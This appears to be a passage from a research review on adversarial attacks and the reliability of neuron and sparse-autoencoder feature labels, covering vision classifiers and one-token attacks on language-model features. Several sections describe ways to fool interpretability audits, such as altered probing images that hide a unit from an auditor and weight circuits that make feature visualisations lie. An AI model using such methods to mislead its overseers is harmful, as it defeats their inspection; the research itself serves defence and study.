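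In a shorter paper under the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) applied network dissection to attacked images. They used the Broden photographs, whose masks mark what a person would still see after the attack. The table gives the percentage of units that matched a concept of each type.

| Network | Images | Textures | Scenes | Parts | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | clean | 13.3 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 17.2 |
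| AlexNet | attacked | 12.1 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| VGG-16 | clean | 11.9 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| VGG-16 | attacked | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-18 | clean | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-18 | attacked | 4.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.1 |

In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, more than four in five object labels disappeared. Texture labels also became much rarer in these two networks, so the problem isn't confined to units for objects, as the 2017 analysis had suggested. AlexNet kept most of its labels, but it had fewer object units to begin with. These figures may overstate how well labels hold, because they count units that match any concept. A unit whose label changed from "bird" to "car" would be counted on both the clean and the attacked images.

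### A false alarm, or a different kind of detector

Unit 147 may be a bird detector that the attack fooled, or it may only ever have detected certain patterns that predict the class "bird" and that accompany birds in ordinary photographs. Dong and colleagues favour the second description. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off in a steamy bathroom can be described as a smoke detector that made a mistake, or as a detector of small airborne particles that people use to find smoke. On ordinary photographs, both descriptions of unit 147 make the same predictions.

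Attacked images alone can't show whether a unit detects birds or the patterns birds usually have, since either kind of unit could fire where there is no bird. Ordinary photographs could help if they separated birds from those patterns. For example, a unit that missed birds in silhouette but responded to a feather boa would be a pattern detector. Bau and colleagues tested their airplane unit on ImageNet photographs, which is the right kind of evidence, but those photographs didn't separate airplanes from their usual patterns.

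If the perturbation that excites a bird unit itself contains something like beaks and eyes, it is reasonable to say the unit was "fooled". In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) argue that perturbations do contain patterns that mean something to people, and that this is evidence against the view that networks and human perception are misaligned. They also generated images and filled in missing parts of images by attacking classifiers, but those classifiers were already robust to attacks, so this result may not carry over to an ordinary VGG-16.

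It would also help to attack the unit without attacking the class. Dong and colleagues' images always combined the two. If someone could activate unit 147 in a photograph of a truck while the network still classified it as a truck, the unit would not simply be following the predicted class, and one could examine which patterns activate it.

Finally, one could trace unit 147's activity back through the lower layers. If it fires on the attacked truck because lower units for feathers and eyes are firing, it is responding to its inputs as usual, and the error began in a lower layer. If the lower units respond much as they do to a normal truck, unit 147 must be reacting to some combination of their activity that real birds rarely produce. The lower units' labels may also fail on attacked images, but a label such as "blue" or "vertical edge" is much easier to check against the pixels.

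The two descriptions are closer than they look. Any detector responds to some pattern, and if a pattern occurred in all birds and nothing else, a unit that responded to it would be detecting birds. It matters more which other images contain the pattern and how likely the network is to be given them. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A label can therefore be right for almost all photographs but wrong for images whose pixel values differ only slightly from theirs.

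On this view, "the attack made the network see a bed" is a fair description only of the layers above the bed unit, which receive a signal that beds normally produce and process it as usual. The layers below may contain nothing bed-like.

### Making one image's activations imitate another's

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made attacked images to which the phrase applies almost literally. They took a source image, such as a car, and an unrelated guide image, such as a dog. They then looked for the image x that solves

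minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(guide)‖₂² subject to ‖x − source‖∞ < δ

where φ gives the activations in one layer. Class labels play no part in this objective. The budget δ was usually 10 on the 0–255 scale, and at that size people could see little or no trace of the guide.

On Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, the attack targeted FC7, the second fully connected layer. At δ = 10, the attacked image's distance to the guide in that layer was on average 12% of the source's distance. Across 100 random pairs of images, the network gave the attacked image the guide's class in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's class. In 71% of cases, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images. Other networks assigned the guide's class 97–100% of the time.

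They also compared these images with ones made by an ordinary attack on the class. For each layer, they computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the activations that were non-zero for the source image and those that were non-zero for the attacked image.

| Caffenet layer | Attack on the class | Attack that imitates a guide |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional | 85% | 60% |
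| Fifth convolutional | 70% | 33% |
| FC7 | 39% | 12% |

After an ordinary attack, most of what was active in the last convolutional layer for the original picture is still active, even though the network gives the wrong class. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that such images are unusual members of the class the network assigns them. When Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to the neighbourhood of the guide, however, the imitations fell within it like natural images, while images from the class attack were a poor fit to their own nearest neighbours. "The network sees a dog" therefore describes the later layers well for an imitation, but for an ordinary attack it leaves out much of the activity that the car still causes.

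Even when an attacked image imitates another image's activations, it doesn't do so throughout the network. Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations at various depths. Reconstructions from the lower layers still resembled the source image, while those from the higher layers resembled the guide, the image being imitated. When the guide is a dog, the higher units respond much as they would to a real dog, so their labels fail because of the input they receive from lower layers.

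Sabour and colleagues replaced Caffenet's trained weights with random ones, and the imitation still worked. With random weights chosen to be at right angles to one another, the distance in FC7 again fell to 12%, and with ordinary random starting weights it fell to 26%. This counts against any explanation in terms of fooled concepts, because the units of an untrained network have not learned to detect anything. Small changes to the pixels can steer later activations towards those of another image in both trained and untrained networks, which suggests that the network's depth and layout matter as well as what its units have learned.

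Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow such large changes to handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures that traces of the guide became visible. On a version of Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the attack on FC7 often stopped before it came close to the guide.

### Sparse autoencoder features after a one-word change

Researchers have also tested whether SAE features keep their meaning under attack, mostly on text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked the features of three language models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, aiming to change the features rather than the model's answer. Each attack could replace or append only a single token (a word or part of a word). Their algorithm uses gradients to shortlist tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best.

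They measured the result by the overlap between two equally large sets of active features, which is the fraction of each set that also appears in the other. Their main test used harmful requests and a Gemma2-9B SAE with about 131,000 features. One well-chosen token cut the overlap between the attacked request and the original request to between 20% and 30%. When they tried to match the features of an unrelated harmless text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. They also succeeded in manipulating over 60% of the individual features they selected, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. They regularly failed to switch on the features with the lowest activation, many of which probably never become active on any input.

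The labels could still be correct if the new token had changed what the text was about. To check this, Li and colleagues trained probes (simple linear classifiers) on the language model's own activations to detect one property in each dataset, such as whether a request is harmful. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals. They conclude that the model's representation of the text had barely changed and that the SAE is at fault.

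The probes can't support a conclusion that strong. Each probe checks one broad property, and a request can stay harmful while its topic changes from explosives to fraud. Changing one word can also change what a sentence means, so some of the newly active features may have described the new text correctly. A second experiment, in which GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, helps to separate these effects. The overlap with the original was still only 66–73%, depending on the model, so harmless rewording replaces about a third of the active features. But no synonym switched any of the individual features that Li and colleagues were tracking. The strongest features seem to keep their meaning under rewording but lose it when someone searches for a word that will disrupt them.

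In the closest parallel to the attacked birds, Li and colleagues picked several well-labelled features from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, found texts that strongly activated them, and switched the features off with one token. They report examples but no success rate.

If a feature's label is trustworthy, the feature's activation should change when the labeled concept changes and stay the same otherwise. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether features change with their concepts in image models. They matched SAE features from the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2 to concepts that people had annotated, then checked the matches by changing particular attributes. Larger SAEs could do worse on this test, so adding features to an SAE doesn't reliably make its features easier to interpret.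 The test deliberately changed the content, so a feature that passes could still fail under an attack that leaves the content unchanged.

### New labels for an unchanged unit

An attack can also happen earlier, while someone is labelling the units. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) altered the probing images, which are used to find out what each unit responds to, without changing the network. They tested network dissection and MILAN, which writes a short description of a unit from the images that activate it most strongly.

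Random noise was enough to change some labels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 changed about 6% of the dissection labels and 29% of the MILAN descriptions in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. At 0.05, which is still hard to notice, it changed 18% and 42%. The MILAN figures include some changes of wording, because Srivastava and colleagues compared descriptions with an automatic similarity score, and their cut-off counted "plants" and "green grass" as different.

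They then designed perturbations for particular units. To turn a bus unit into a bed unit, they used PGD to minimise

(unit's average activation on bus pixels) − (unit's average activation on bed pixels)

within an L∞ budget. For unit 191, they altered 2,532 of the 63,296 Broden images, or 4%. With a budget of 2/255, the unit's IoU for "bus" fell to 0.10. With 3/255, dissection labelled the unit "bed", with an IoU of 0.17.

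So few images can have such a large effect because dissection always counts a fixed share of positions as active, which in this version is the top 0.5%, or 5,000 positions out of a million. Suppose the attack raises the unit's activation at 3,000 positions on beds above its activation everywhere else. Those positions then displace 3,000 others from the top 5,000, many of them on buses. The unit responds to those buses exactly as before, but the method no longer counts those positions as active.

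Here are the percentages of units whose dissection label Srivastava and colleagues could change in the VGG-16, using fewer than 10% of the images:

| Layer | Any new label, ε = 2/255 | Any new label, ε = 4/255 | Chosen label, ε = 2/255 | Chosen label, ε = 4/255 | Chosen label, ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 48% | 52% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| conv3_3 | 35% | 58% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| conv4_3 | 57% | 96% | 0% | 30% | 47% |
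| conv5_3 | 71% | 96% | 8% | 49% | 57% |

When an attack could use any new label, it succeeded in changing labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials, but labels for colours and textures were harder to change. So the labels most useful for explaining an error are also the easiest to corrupt. Srivastava and colleagues describe an auditor who looks for units that respond to skin colour and relies on probing images from the company under audit. The company could hide such a unit by supplying altered images.

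This attack comes close to the experiment that would distinguish between the two descriptions of unit 147, because it targets a unit rather than a class. It would help to know whether the altered images kept their original classes. Srivastava and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on the probing set fell by less than 2%. But in the MILAN version of the bus experiment, they altered only 800 of 36,500 images, so accuracy could have fallen by at most 2.2 percentage points even if the network had misclassified all of them. An auditor would probably not notice the tampering from such a small drop, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the network classified the 800 images.

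The sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues would not catch this kind of corruption, because they damage the concept labels, while Srivastava and colleagues change the unit's activations. IoU passes the sanity checks, yet dissection, which relies on IoU, gave new labels to nearly all the units in the deeper layers. IoU is not at fault, because unit 191 does respond more to beds on the altered images. A label describes a unit on a particular set of images, and no scoring rule can guarantee that it holds on a different set.

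The checks cast doubt on some labels even before any attack. The label "bird head" rests on top images, so it has only passed a recall test and may be too broad. Even if unit 147 had always failed to respond to most birds, its top 500 photographs could still all have shown bird heads. Some of the mismatch on attacked images might therefore come from an error in the original label. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose true concept they knew and tested how consistently each rule ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Correlation dropped to 0.66 when they computed it on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs, a common shortcut for language-model features. Such a sample leaves out most cases where the concept is present but the unit's activation is low.

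Other labels come from computer-generated pictures. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the unit's activation as high as possible, and a person then interprets the result. This is much like an adversarial attack on a single unit, except that there is no source image to stay close to. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that these pictures can be completely unrelated to what a unit does on photographs.

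They did so by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation at any stage of the process. Three new units combine them:

B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph that E recognises as one, but anybody who visualises it gets a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer and could make the visualisations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.5% of the time.

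They achieved the same in a ResNet-50 without a classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added filters that output zero up to the highest activation seen on natural images and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require control over the network's weights, and Geirhos and colleagues present them mainly as a proof of concept. Their test of unmodified networks matters more for ordinary labels. A good visualisation of a "cat" unit should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer, treating the similarity between two photographs of the same class as the best possible result, and found that visualisations and natural images take largely different paths through the network.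 A label based on an optimised picture may therefore not describe what the unit does on photographs, even if no one has tampered with the network.

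## Measuring how much a single unit can change the decision

A unit still affects the class scores even if its label doesn't hold for attacked images, and that effect can be measured without knowing what the unit detects. Researchers have used the word "sensitivity" for two different quantities. The activation change is how far an attack moves a unit's activation from its value on the clean image. The Δ-value is how far the activation would have to move to flip the decision while every other unit in the layer stays at its clean value. An attack can move one unit a long way with almost no effect on the decision and hardly move another that could flip it with a small change.

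### How far a unit would have to move

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, define the Δ-value of a unit for an image x as the number δ, positive or negative, of smallest magnitude that makes the model misclassify x when added to the unit's output. A unit with a Δ-value near zero is sensitive. They wanted a measure that would not depend on a particular attack or norm, so the definition doesn't refer to pixels.

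For most units, finding Δ takes a search, since the later layers respond to δ in a nonlinear way. For units that feed straight into the logits, there is a formula. Adding δ to such a unit raises the true class's logit by δ times the unit's weight to that class, and a rival's logit by δ times its weight to the rival. The margin becomes

(l_true − l_rival) + δ · (w_true − w_rival)

where l is a logit and w a weight. Setting this to zero and solving for δ gives

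Δ = (l_true − l_rival) / (w_rival − w_true)

At exactly this value the two classes tie, and any further movement flips the decision.

Suppose the margin is 2. If the unit's weight to the rival exceeds its weight to the true class by 0.4, the unit must rise by Δ = 2 / 0.4 = 5 to close the margin. With a difference of 0.02, Δ is 100. If the weight to the true class is larger, Δ is negative and the unit must fall. Many units pass through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so they can't fall below zero. A unit at 3 with a Δ of −5 therefore can't flip the decision.

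The smallest change to a unit that flips the decision may produce a class other than the runner-up. Suppose an image's score for "cat" is 2 higher than its score for "dog" and 6 higher than its score for "truck". A unit with a weight difference of 0.02 for "dog" and 0.6 for "truck" needs to move by 100 to produce "dog" but only by 10 to produce "truck", so its Δ is 10.

Whether a change of 5 is large depends on the unit's usual range. The code for Suri (2020) subtracts each unit's mean activation from Δ, divides by the standard deviation, and ranks units by the result. Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense, but subtracting the mean is odd because Δ is a change and the mean is a level. The result is only right for a unit that starts at zero.

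Large shifts can also mislead when a unit doesn't feed straight into the logits. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a small artificial circuit in which shifting the activations by the average difference between two classes flips the decision, but only by switching on a unit that is silent for every natural example. Moving the shifted activations back into the range that natural examples cover removes the flip. Units that feed straight into the logits avoid this problem because no other units lie in between, but for earlier units, a large Δ may depend on a pathway to the wrong class that ordinary images never activate.

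Weight size alone is a poor substitute for Δ. A unit with weights of 0.52 to the rival and 0.50 to the true class has large weights, but at a margin of 2 its Δ is 100. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tested rankings by weight on ResNets, disturbing the weights of one tenth of the neurons at a time. On CIFAR-10, disturbing the top tenth by 5% sharply cut a ResNet-18's accuracy, while disturbing the other groups had little effect. On Mini-ImageNet, however, a fixed disturbance of 0.04 to the lowest tenth also caused a steep drop. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) derives a counterpart of Δ for weight changes, which is the smallest change to the final layer's weights that brings an image's margin to zero.

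### Small movements add up

If an attack moves a last-layer unit by d, it closes a fraction d/Δ of the margin to a given rival. The fractions add up across units, so that rival overtakes the true class once

Σ dᵤ / Δᵤ > 1

where the sum runs over all units u in the layer and every Δ refers to the same rival.

A single unit can meet this condition by moving slightly more than its Δ. But suppose a layer has 512 units, each with a Δ of 100, so that none could plausibly flip the decision alone. If an attack moves each unit by 0.2 in the harmful direction, the sum is 512 × 0.2 / 100 = 1.024, and the decision flips. High Δ-values throughout a layer therefore don't make a network safe, because Δ doesn't measure how far a perturbation within the budget can move many units at once.

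### Attacks aimed at one unit

Suri and Evans also used Δ-values to design attacks. They took a clean image x and computed the output the model would give if unit i moved by its Δ while everything else stayed the same. They then searched within the budget for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖ D(x′) − D̃ᵢ(x) ‖₂

where D(x′) is the model's output on the altered image and D̃ᵢ(x) is the output they had computed for the shifted unit. They ran this attack separately for each of the 1, 4, 8 or 16 most sensitive units, and counted an image as a success if any of the runs changed the model's answer.

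The table gives success rates in percent. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. PGD used 100 steps with 20 restarts.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 1 unit | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.0 | 34.1 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (L2) | 86.7 | 13.3 | 38.4 | 50.8 | 66.7 | 71.2 |
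| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (L∞) | 78.3 | 15.7 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained (L2) | 57.9 | 34.9 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained (L∞) | 62.4 | 31.9 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 62.3 |

Success rates under L2 budgets followed much the same pattern, rising from 33.0% with one unit to 97.7% with 16 on the standard CIFAR-10 model. On the L2-trained ImageNet model, the rate fell from 48.1% with four units to 46.0% with eight. This drop gives an idea of the noise, because it couldn't happen if the eight units included the same four and the runs were otherwise identical.

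On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the rise from 34.1% to 99.9% is roughly what independent attempts would produce if each had a 34.1% chance of success. At least one would succeed in 81% of cases after four attempts, 96% after eight and 99.9% after 16. The adversarially trained models don't follow this pattern. For the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model, 16 independent attempts at 15.7% would reach about 93%, but the actual figure is 47.9%, so some images evidently resist the attack whichever unit it starts from.

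The PGD result overstated the robustness of one CIFAR-10 model, which Suri and Evans had trained to have high Δ-values. The single-unit attack succeeded on 66.9% of images when it tried 16 units, while PGD succeeded on only 49.5%.

### Why one unit need not be responsible

The 98.1% success rate with one unit doesn't establish that a single neuron can make an ImageNet classifier fail. The chosen unit only supplies the target output. The loss above compares outputs, so the attack can reach that target by changing the activations of any units.

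In the last layer, the target is the clean logits plus Δ times the chosen unit's weights. VGG-19 turns 512 activations into ten logits, so many combinations of activations give the same logits. An attack could leave the chosen unit unchanged and close the entire margin by slightly changing many others.

Suri's code stays closer to a single-unit attack than the published loss. Its target keeps every activation in the last layer at its clean value except the chosen unit's, which is shifted by Δ, and an extra term puts ten times as much weight on that unit. This discourages the attack from moving other units but doesn't prevent it. By default, the code picks the best altered image by how badly the model does on the original class, and it counts any change of class as a success. An optional check records whether the chosen unit reached its Δ, but Suri and Evans don't report its results in the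 paper.

Suri and Evans's results show that attacks often succeeded without the targeted unit reaching its Δ-value. On the adversarially trained models, success fell as Δ rose, up to about the 400th of the 512 units, then showed no clear pattern. They explain that the remaining units hardly vary over the dataset, so no input is likely to reach their Δ-values. Attacks aimed at these units still found images that the model misclassified, so other units must have closed the margin on those images.

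The decline over the first 400 units shows that Δ is related to how easily the attack succeeds. This may be partly because a high Δ makes the target harder to match. The shift has to be just large enough to close the margin to one rival, but it also changes the logit of every other class by Δ times that class's weight, so these changes grow with Δ.

For a unit in the last layer, the fraction d/Δ would settle how responsible the unit was for the changed decision. Here d is the chosen unit's actual movement on an image where the attack succeeded. A fraction near 1 would mean that the unit closed the margin nearly alone. A fraction near 0.05 would mean that the attack started from that unit but succeeded mostly through the others.

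### How far attacks move units

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured the activation change itself. Their sensitivity for a convolutional unit is

σ = average over image pairs of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / (number of positions in the map)

where F(x) is the unit's activation map on the clean image and F(x′) its map on the attacked one. This is the average absolute change per position. Unlike Xu and colleagues' v(k), which only registers positions that switch on or off, it counts changes of any size.

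They then compared σ with each last-layer unit's contribution to the wrong class, which is its activation on the attacked image times its weight to that class. The images came from targeted PGD attacks on a VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) and a ResNet-18 (200 ImageNet classes). On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.428 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across target classes, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. On ImageNet, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes.

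Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitive units contribute most to the misclassification, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a moderate correlation. Part of that correlation arises because both measures include the attacked activation, so a unit with large activations tends to score high on both. The contribution measure also omits the unit's effect on the true class's logit, but a unit that raises the logits of the true and wrong classes equally doesn't help the attack.

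They also compared the two lists of 20 top-ranked units, using a similarity score based on the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. The score averaged 0.554 on CIFAR-10. This average is hard to interpret because, under their formula, two lists of equal length with nothing in common would score 0.5, yet their lowest score was 0.46.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of layers is more informative. For attacks towards ten different target classes, the most sensitive units were largely the same in the lower layers but varied a lot in the upper ones. They suggest that the lower layers represent edges and textures that all classes use. SAEgis similarly showed that SAE features from an early layer carried over to a new attack better than those from later layers.

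To compare layers whose activations differ in size, Zhang and colleagues divided each unit's change by its total clean activation. In a standard VGG-16 under PGD with a budget of 8/255, this ratio rose from 1.18 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.88 in the thirteenth, so the average change was larger than the clean activation. In an adversarially trained VGG-16, it rose from 0.42 to 0.66. The ratio was far higher after a ReLU than before it, and they conclude that ReLUs amplify the error. But a ReLU can't increase the difference between two numbers. The ratio more likely rises because the ReLU removes much of the clean activation, which shrinks the denominator.

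Suri and Evans found similar distributions of Δ in a standard VGG-19 and one adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations, although PGD succeeded only about half as often on the trained model. This could happen if adversarial training makes it harder to move the units by changing pixels but leaves the last layer's decision about as easy to change. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and Suri and Evans plotted rescaled values.

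In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) use activation changes to score whole networks. They perturb the input, measure how much the outputs of chosen neurons change, and rate networks with smaller changes as more robust. They also use the measure to detect attacked images, which they describe as always less stable than clean ones.

### Putting attacked values into a clean run

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, object that a change in a unit's activation is only correlated with the attack and doesn't show how the unit makes the model fail. They instead used activation patching, in which they ran a clean image through the first convolutional layer, replaced one or more channels with their values from the attacked image, and ran the rest of the network on the result. They used only images that the model classified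 correctly when clean.

On CIFAR-10, they attacked their ResNet-20, which had 16 channels in that layer, with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that depends less on hand-chosen settings. Replacing a single channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Replacing the worst combination of three lowered it by 98, although most of the 560 possible combinations had little effect. In an EfficientNetV2 with 32 first-layer channels, replacing certain sets of four lowered accuracy by more than half. A small network that only told the digits 3 and 7 apart stayed accurate until they had replaced nearly half of its 16 channels.

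This is better evidence about particular units than the single-unit attacks provide, because the other channels keep their clean values. It shows that the changes in three channels can be enough to cause the error, but the attack may not have needed them, since the changes in the other 13 might also have been enough.

The number of channels also depended on the attack. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, and with an attack that uses only the model's outputs, accuracy fell severely only after Coppola and Lee replaced nearly all the channels. I suspect this is because PGD goes well past the decision boundary, while a minimal Carlini-Wagner perturbation barely crosses it, so leaving out part of its effect usually restores the right answer. But when they ranked the combinations by how much each changed the logits, the rankings were mostly the same for all three attacks.

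Channels with larger filter weights tended to rank as more vulnerable. Larger weights amplify the ordinary signal as well as any perturbation, so a channel may rank high partly because the network relies on it more.

### Whether the rankings would agree

Here is a made-up example with four last-layer units and a margin of 2. A unit's weight difference is its weight to the rival class minus its weight to the true class.

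| Unit | Clean → attacked activation | Weight difference | Activation change | Δ | Share of margin closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 → 4.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −4 | 5% |
| B | 1 → 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| C | 0 → 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 6.7 | 60% |
| D | 10 → 16 | 0.02 | 6 | 100 | 6% |

Ranked by Δ from most to least sensitive, the units are A, B, C and D. Ranking them by activation change reverses the order. Neither ranking puts unit C first, although it contributed most to changing the decision. If D's weights are 0.52 to the rival class and 0.50 to the true class, it adds 8.3 to the rival's logit on the attacked image and 8.0 to the true class's. D would rank high on Zhang and colleagues' contribution measure even though these increases nearly cancel.

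Rescaling gives another reason to distrust both rankings when units have different ranges. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output for any image. But it makes the unit's activation change and its Δ ten times larger, while the share d/Δ stays the same.

Rankings have also differed on a real network. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an interactive system that ranks the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 in two ways.

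One method ranks units by how much their active regions overlap with the image's vulnerable regions, measured by intersection over union (IoU). It maps the vulnerable regions by copying one small square at a time from the attacked image into the clean one and recording how far the probability of the original class falls, or that of the wrong class rises.

The other ranking uses each unit's contribution to the logits. The system multiplies the unit's average activation by its weight to the original class for clean images, and by its weight to the wrong class for attacked ones. It then computes a range of typical values for each class and ranks units by the gap between the two ranges. Because clean and attacked images use different weights, a unit can show a gap even if the attack doesn't change its activation. For example, a unit with an activation of 2 on both images, a weight of 0.5 to the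 original class and a weight of 0 to the wrong class would have values of 1 and 0.

Unit 403 ranked high by overlap on a picture of a cat that the network classified as "dog" after an attack. The unit's active region moved from the cat's face to its feet, and Li, Wang and colleagues saw the same shift on other attacked cats. Its activation times weight hardly changed, so it did not stand out in the ranking by gap. The researchers treat this as a success for the overlap ranking. However, this network averages each map to a single number before the final layer, so where the activity occurs in the map can't affect the class. The shift clearly shows that the attack changed what the network responded to, but unit 403 can have had little direct part in producing "dog".

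The gap ranking led to a more convincing pair of units. Unit 476 responded to wheels on planes, and unit 214 to wheels on cars. When an attack turned a plane into a "car", unit 476 stopped responding and unit 214 began responding to the plane's wheels. Attacks on cars had the opposite effect. Suri and Evans had used almost the same example to explain why a classifier shouldn't rely too much on one feature. They suggested that a plane's tyres could fool a model that used tyres to recognise vehicles.

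The measures also differ in what they require:

| Measure | Attacked images | Classes | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-value | not needed | true class and rivals | formula for the last layer, search elsewhere |
| σ, as Zhang and colleagues define it | needed | none, beyond those the attack uses | any |
| Overlap with vulnerable regions | needed | original or wrong class | last convolutional |
| Gap in activation times weight | needed | original and wrong class | last convolutional |
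| Channel replacement, as in Coppola and Lee | needed | true class for accuracy, none for change in logits | any, but tested on the first |

Δ is the only one of the five measures that a researcher can compute before choosing an attack, so it can't show which units a particular attack used. The other four depend on the attack, its budget and the images, so a ranking from PGD at 8/255 may not hold for a weaker or differently designed attack. None of the five uses concept labels, so finding out what a vulnerable unit detects is a separate task.

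## Removing, restoring and monitoring units

If a few units cause the error on an attacked image, removing them or restoring their clean values should undo it. Testing this requires changing the units while the network processes the attacked image and checking whether its answer changes, because neither a unit's activation change nor its Δ-value can show whether the error will go away.

### Patching and ablation on an attacked image

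Activation patching, the method Coppola and Lee used, has several other names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "interchange intervention" among them. For the ski resort that an attack turned into a "bedroom", the experiment would go like this:

1. Run the clean photograph through the network and save every unit's activation map.
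2. Run the attacked photograph and record the ski-resort and bedroom logits.
3. Run the attacked photograph again, but overwrite the chosen unit's map with its saved clean map and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the new logits with the recorded ones.

A common measure is the share of the lost logit gap that the patch restores:

patch effect = (g_patched − g_attacked) / (g_clean − g_attacked)

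where g is the ski-resort logit minus the bedroom logit. Suppose g is 4 on the clean image, −6 on the attacked one and −3 after the patch. The patch effect is 3/10, or 0.3, and the network still answers "bedroom". In this case, a patch would have to restore more than 0.6 of the gap to change the answer. Values below 0 or above 1 can also occur, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a patch may overshoot the clean result or push the model the wrong way.

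Coppola and Lee patched in the opposite direction, from the attacked run into the clean one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that the direction determines whether an experiment tests sufficiency or necessity. Their experiment tests whether a unit's change is sufficient for the error, while restoring the clean value in the attacked run tests whether the change was necessary, given everything else the attack did.

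A change can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose an attack acts through two last-layer units, A and B, and the clean margin is 2.

| Attack | Each unit lowers the margin by | Margin under attack | Margin with only A attacked | Margin with only A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 (right) | 0.5 (right) |
| Strong | 2.5 | −3 | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |

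Under the weak attack, the error requires both changes. Under the strong attack, either change is sufficient on its own, so a researcher who restored one unit at a time would never recover the right answer. The patch effect of each unit is 0.5 in both cases. PGD, which overshoots the decision boundary, is more likely to produce the strong case than the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Ablation needs no clean copy of the image, so a defender could use it on images of unknown origin, but it is a cruder test. Setting the bed unit to zero probably undoes most of what the attack did to it, since the unit would have had little to respond to on the clean ski slope. Setting the snow unit to zero adds to the attack's effect, because the attack had already lowered it. Ablation can therefore reverse promotion but not suppression, and a unit may have helped cause the error even if removing it doesn't bring back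 the right answer.

One successful patch is weak evidence on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, patches to unrelated units as a control, and tests on held-out inputs. For an attack, testing on held-out inputs means choosing the units on some images and restoring them on others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* treats patching a neuron as a special case of patching a subspace, so the same experiment would also work with an SAE feature.

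### How much one restored unit recovers

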